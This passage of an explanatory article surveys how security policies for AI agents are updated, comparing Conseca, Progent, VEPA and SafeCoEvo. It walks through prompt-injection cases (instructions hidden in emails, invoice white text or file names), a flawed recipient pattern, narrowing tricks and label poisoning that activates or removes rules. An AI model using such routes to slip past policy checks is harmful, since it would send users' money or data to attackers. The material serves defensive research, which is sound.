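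An emergency refusal should therefore take one of a few fixed forms that engineers have tested in advance, such as blocking a supplier, switching off a tool or lowering a limit. If the fast route accepted any new text pattern, it could cause another outage like the one in 2019. Each refusal should expire after a few days unless a second person renews it.

People must be able to use this route when everything else has failed. After its outages, Cloudflare set up backup ways to log in to 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. It also changed its servers to keep the last working configuration when they can't read a new one. If there is no working configuration, some services let traffic through unchecked. A payment filter can also keep the last valid policy, but if it has none, it should refuse every payment.

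### Changes approved in advance

Some regulators of AI let a company get certain changes approved in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change. The maker can instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

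Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on the market. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

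Both provisions cover AI systems rather than output filters specifically, although a filter inside a medical device or a high-risk system may count as part of it. Their approach is still useful for filters. The company's plan could let the finance director set the limit in Rule 2 anywhere between €3,000 and €5,000 after the change passes a fixed set of tests. It could also approve a class of changes, such as any new version that permits nothing the old one refused and alters fewer than 1% of last month's decisions. The instalment rule, with its exception for rent, would qualify because it alters only two of 400 decisions. A rule for a new card-payment tool would still need the full procedure because the old policy refused every use of that tool.

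## Rules proposed by a model

In the update procedures described so far, a person writes each new rule. That is practical for an agent that only pays invoices, but a general office assistant might clear out a mailbox and then book flights, and nobody can write a suitable policy for every request in advance. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that a policy written once will be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. For example, the policy should allow the assistant to delete emails when the user wants to get rid of junk, but not when the user wants a summary of the inbox. Asking the user to confirm every action doesn't help much, because people get tired and approve too much.

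Several research groups therefore let a language model write the rules and have ordinary code enforce them. Some of their systems write a policy for one task and then discard it, so a bad rule lasts only for that task. Others keep a single policy and revise it as they learn from many tasks, so a bad rule also affects later tasks.

### A new policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, separates the model that acts from the model that writes the policy. The acting model reads emails and files as it works. Before the acting model starts, the policy model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any other information the developer has chosen to trust. For each tool, the policy model writes whether the acting model may use it, what pattern each value must match, and a reason in plain English. Fixed code then checks every proposed action against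 the policy.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to work.com addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. An instruction hidden in an email can't change these rules, because the policy model never reads the email.

The policy model can still make mistakes. As printed, the example's pattern for recipients requires only that the address contain "@work.com". The fixed code would enforce that rule as written and accept eve@work.com.thief.example, an address controlled by whoever owns thief.example.

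Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks of their own. The agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but it comes from one planted email and a small set of tasks.

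Tsai and Bagdasarian openly list Conseca's policy model among the parts they trust, although *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes the model is safe only implicitly. Their design trusts a model that reads very little instead of one that reads everything, which is an improvement if attackers can't write any of what it reads. But the prototype's trusted information includes file names, and a supplier can choose the name of an invoice file, so a thief could put an instruction there.

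The same critique warns that an attacker could lead the acting model to propose steps that look harmless individually but do harm together. Conseca's patterns cover one action at a time, so they would miss a €7,000 invoice paid in two instalments.

### A solver between the model and the policy

Sometimes nobody can tell what a task requires until the agent has started it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted on Slack. Whoever wrote a policy before the agent read the list would have had no reason to allow any of that.

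Progent therefore lets a model revise the policy during the task:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes an initial policy. Here, it allows only a search for the colleague's email.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the result might justify a change. It doesn't see the result at this stage, so an attacker's text can't influence the decision.
3. If a change might be justified, the model reads the result and writes a new policy.
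4. A solver checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one refused.
5. If it doesn't, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

Only a change that tightens the rules, which Shi and colleagues call a narrowing, can therefore take effect without approval. They call any other change, such as adding the Slack tool, an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose allowing the inbox to be forwarded to a stranger, the solver reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. According to Fei and colleagues, no safe gate can accept more than narrowings without a record of who wrote each rule.

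A narrowing can still help a thief. Suppose the user says "Pay the Nordhof invoice", and the model, which doesn't know the account number, allows payments to any account. White text in the invoice then leads the model to restrict payments to the thief's account. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect immediately. The solver's guarantee therefore depends on how good the initial policy is. A missing account number also enabled most of the successful attacks when *NOMOS* tested Progent.

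The operator can add fixed rules that Progent applies before the model's policy. The combined policy can still allow more than the fixed rules alone, although Shi and colleagues state that it never does, because their algorithm applies the model's policy to any call that no fixed rule matches. If the operator writes "Allow payments up to €5,000", a €7,000 payment matches no fixed rule, and the model's policy could allow it. To prevent this, the operator has to write "Forbid payments above €5,000" instead.

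### What Progent's results measure

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's output therefore had no effect, and the results mainly measure how well the model writes policies.

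The initial policy, without any revisions, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it had read anything from an attacker.

When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would always reject a malicious recipient, and a real reviewer might not. The reviewer's workload looks manageable, since only 6% of updates were expansions. Attacks that told the model to loosen the policy raised the attacks' success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

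### Rules learned from many tasks

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that starts empty and grows as people report which of its decisions were right. The system turns each action into a typed event, a record whose fields take values from fixed lists, and applies the policy to that record rather than directly to text. The fields describe the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. For instance, the data might be "confidential" and the recipient "external". Software can fill in some fields from logs, and a small language model fills in the rest, using "unknown" where it finds no evidence.

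A rule consists of a decision and conditions on these fields, such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external". If no rule matches an event, the decision has to be made outside the policy.

Two rules conflict if they could match the same event and give opposite decisions. This is easy to check, because each condition only restricts a field to certain values. Two rules can match the same event exactly when, for every field, at least one value satisfies both. VEPA rejects any policy that contains a conflict, so the order of the rules in a policy never affects the decision.

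It separates proposing a rule from verifying it and from activating it:

1. The active rules decide a batch of events. People then label some of the events with the correct decision.
2. A larger language model studies the mistakes and proposes edits to the policy. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
3. A verifier made of ordinary code rejects the edited policy if any rule is malformed or any two rules conflict. It returns the conflicting pair so that the model can try again.
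4. More code scores each remaining policy on how many past mistakes it repairs and how many correct decisions it preserves. After up to 30 proposals, VEPA chooses the policy whose weaker score is highest.
5. A rule in the chosen policy becomes active only when its estimated error rate is low enough.

For the last step, let s be the number of labelled events on which the rule gave the correct decision, and c the number on which it was wrong. VEPA initially treats every possible error rate q as equally likely. After the evidence, q has the distribution

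q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

Let U be the value that q stays below with probability 1 − δ. The rule is active if and only if

U ≤ τ

Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 0.05 and δ to 0.5, which makes U the median estimate of the error rate. If the rule has made no mistakes, U = 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)), which first falls below 0.05 at s = 13 correct decisions (U ≈ 0.048). With one mistake, the rule needs about 32 correct decisions, and with two it needs about 51. A rule that later makes too many mistakes becomes inactive again.

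Thirteen correct decisions are weak evidence, because by the same formula there is still a 49% chance (0.95^14) that the rule's error rate is above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 correct decisions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lower standard so that the policy could grow from few labels. They also acknowledge that the examples that inspired a rule count as evidence for it, which makes the estimate too optimistic.

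### How accurate the learned rules are

The main test mixed three benchmarks of recorded agent behaviour. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed dangers and needless refusals. LiSA and AGrail, the two rivals in the table, store their lessons in ordinary language for a model to interpret:

| Labels that the systems learned from | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all events | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
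| 5% of all events | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Half of all events, with 10% of the labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| False labels concentrated on prompt injections | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The score of 0.86 is based only on the events that VEPA's active rules decided. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the benchmarks separately, the rules covered about 80% to 89% of events by the final round.

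VEPA outperformed the methods it was compared with, but it isn't accurate enough to protect a bank account. The test data contain almost equal numbers of safe and unsafe events, so a score of 0.86 means roughly one decision in seven was wrong. Every active rule had an estimated error rate of 5% or less, so those estimates were evidently too low.

Removing the verifier, which checks consistency, lowered the score by 0.13, while removing the activation test, which requires evidence, lowered it by only 0.03. The verifier therefore contributed much more, at least with such a lenient threshold.

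The updates also caused VEPA to get 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA. Either rate is too high for a company that needs its hard limits to survive every update.

### Does the model control enforcement?

Nguyen and colleagues say that VEPA lets models adapt the policy "without directly controlling enforcement". This is true once an event has its typed form and an active rule covers it, because fixed code then makes the decision.

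The verifier, however, checks only form and consistency. A policy whose single rule is "allow every payment" passes because it is well formed and free of conflicts, so detecting that the rule is bad requires the labels.

A model also supplies many of the facts. If white text in an invoice says that the finance director has approved a payment, the small model might record the payment as authorised. Its instructions forbid this without evidence, but an attacker may get around them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and limit their guarantee to what happens after this step. The same problem arises when a model decides which files are bank files for Rule 4.

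In the complete system, another model judges any event that no active rule covers. If coverage matched that reported for the separate benchmarks, this model would directly decide between 11% and 20% of events.

### Poisoned feedback

Whoever supplies the labels can influence which rules take effect, even if every label is correct. Suppose a thief sends 13 small, harmless requests of one kind, and clerks correctly label each of them "allow". If the model has proposed a rule that allows all such requests, these labels can activate the rule, which can then let through a harmful fourteenth request.

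False labels can also remove protections. A refusal rule with 31 correct decisions and no mistakes is active, but a single false label makes it inactive, because a rule with one mistake needs about 32 correct decisions to be active.

Nguyen and colleagues tested deliberate poisoning by corrupting 10% of the labels, all of them on prompt-injection examples. VEPA still improved from 0.68 to 0.83, while the best alternative reached 0.81. This is good evidence that concentrated errors don't ruin VEPA's average performance. But a thief needs only one useful rule, and that rule would hardly change the average. The test didn't include an attacker who chose labels to activate a particular rule. Nguyen and colleagues list stronger defences against targeted poisoning as future work.

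An operator could make such attacks harder by counting only labels added after a rule was created, accepting labels only from named staff, and requiring more evidence for permissions than for refusals. VEPA's formula already allows a separate threshold for each.

### Leaving the last word to the agent

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns after every task but relies much less on fixed enforcement. A model turns each task's outcome into written advice for the agent, including safety principles, lessons from past tasks and limits on its actions. The system also retrains a separate guard model from time to time. It automatically checks only the structure of new advice.

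The agent's instructions describe the advice as non-binding. The model that writes the advice must not set up automatic blocking or override the agent's "final decision authority". But according to another passage, the guard's decisions govern what may run, so the guard's exact power is unclear from the paper.

With the guard, 14.0% of 1,024 tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 24.1% for the strongest rival and 74.7% with no protection. The agent also completed more tasks than it did with the rival. But on 100 new tasks that tested ordinary safety, the unsafe share rose from 17% before learning to 23% afterwards, and it returned to 17% only after the researchers trained the guard on more experience. Because the rules are advice, no fixed check preserves an earlier protection when new advice weakens it.

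### Controlled updating or a trusted model?

Taken literally, even the weakest ban on runtime rule changes excludes most of this, because it says that the model cannot change the rules. The designs still differ in how much a model can loosen:

| Design | When a model can loosen the rules | How it compares with the three strengths of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | When it writes a new task's policy | Meets all three during a task, but none across tasks |
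| Progent, refusing all expansions | When it writes a new task's policy | Breaks all three literally, but only by tightening during a task |
| Progent, approving all expansions | At any step | Meets none |
| VEPA | Whenever enough labels support a looser rule | Meets none |
| SafeCoEvo | After any task | Meets none, and much of its policy is advice |

Supporters of VEPA can fairly describe it as controlled updating, because it checks every edit for conflicts, tests it on past cases and withdraws rules that perform badly. People who update rules by hand often skip these steps, and they make mistakes too. For an agent with open-ended tasks, the realistic alternative to VEPA may be a loose fixed policy that nobody revises.

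Critics can reply that these checks don't replace a person who understands what a rule is for. The policy models in Conseca and Progent also belong to the trusted computing base, because their worst output could lead to a forbidden payment. The model that fills in VEPA's events belongs to it too.

The critics are right about what has to be trusted, but keeping the five accounts-payable rules as a fixed outer policy would limit the damage from a bad task policy. This protects a general office assistant less, because its outer policy has to be more permissive.

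For the accounts-payable company, VEPA would be more useful for drafting rules. The company could let new refusals take effect automatically but send every new permission, and every removal of a refusal, through its normal release procedure. Poisoned labels could still block an honest supplier until someone noticed, but a person would have to approve any rule that let more money out.
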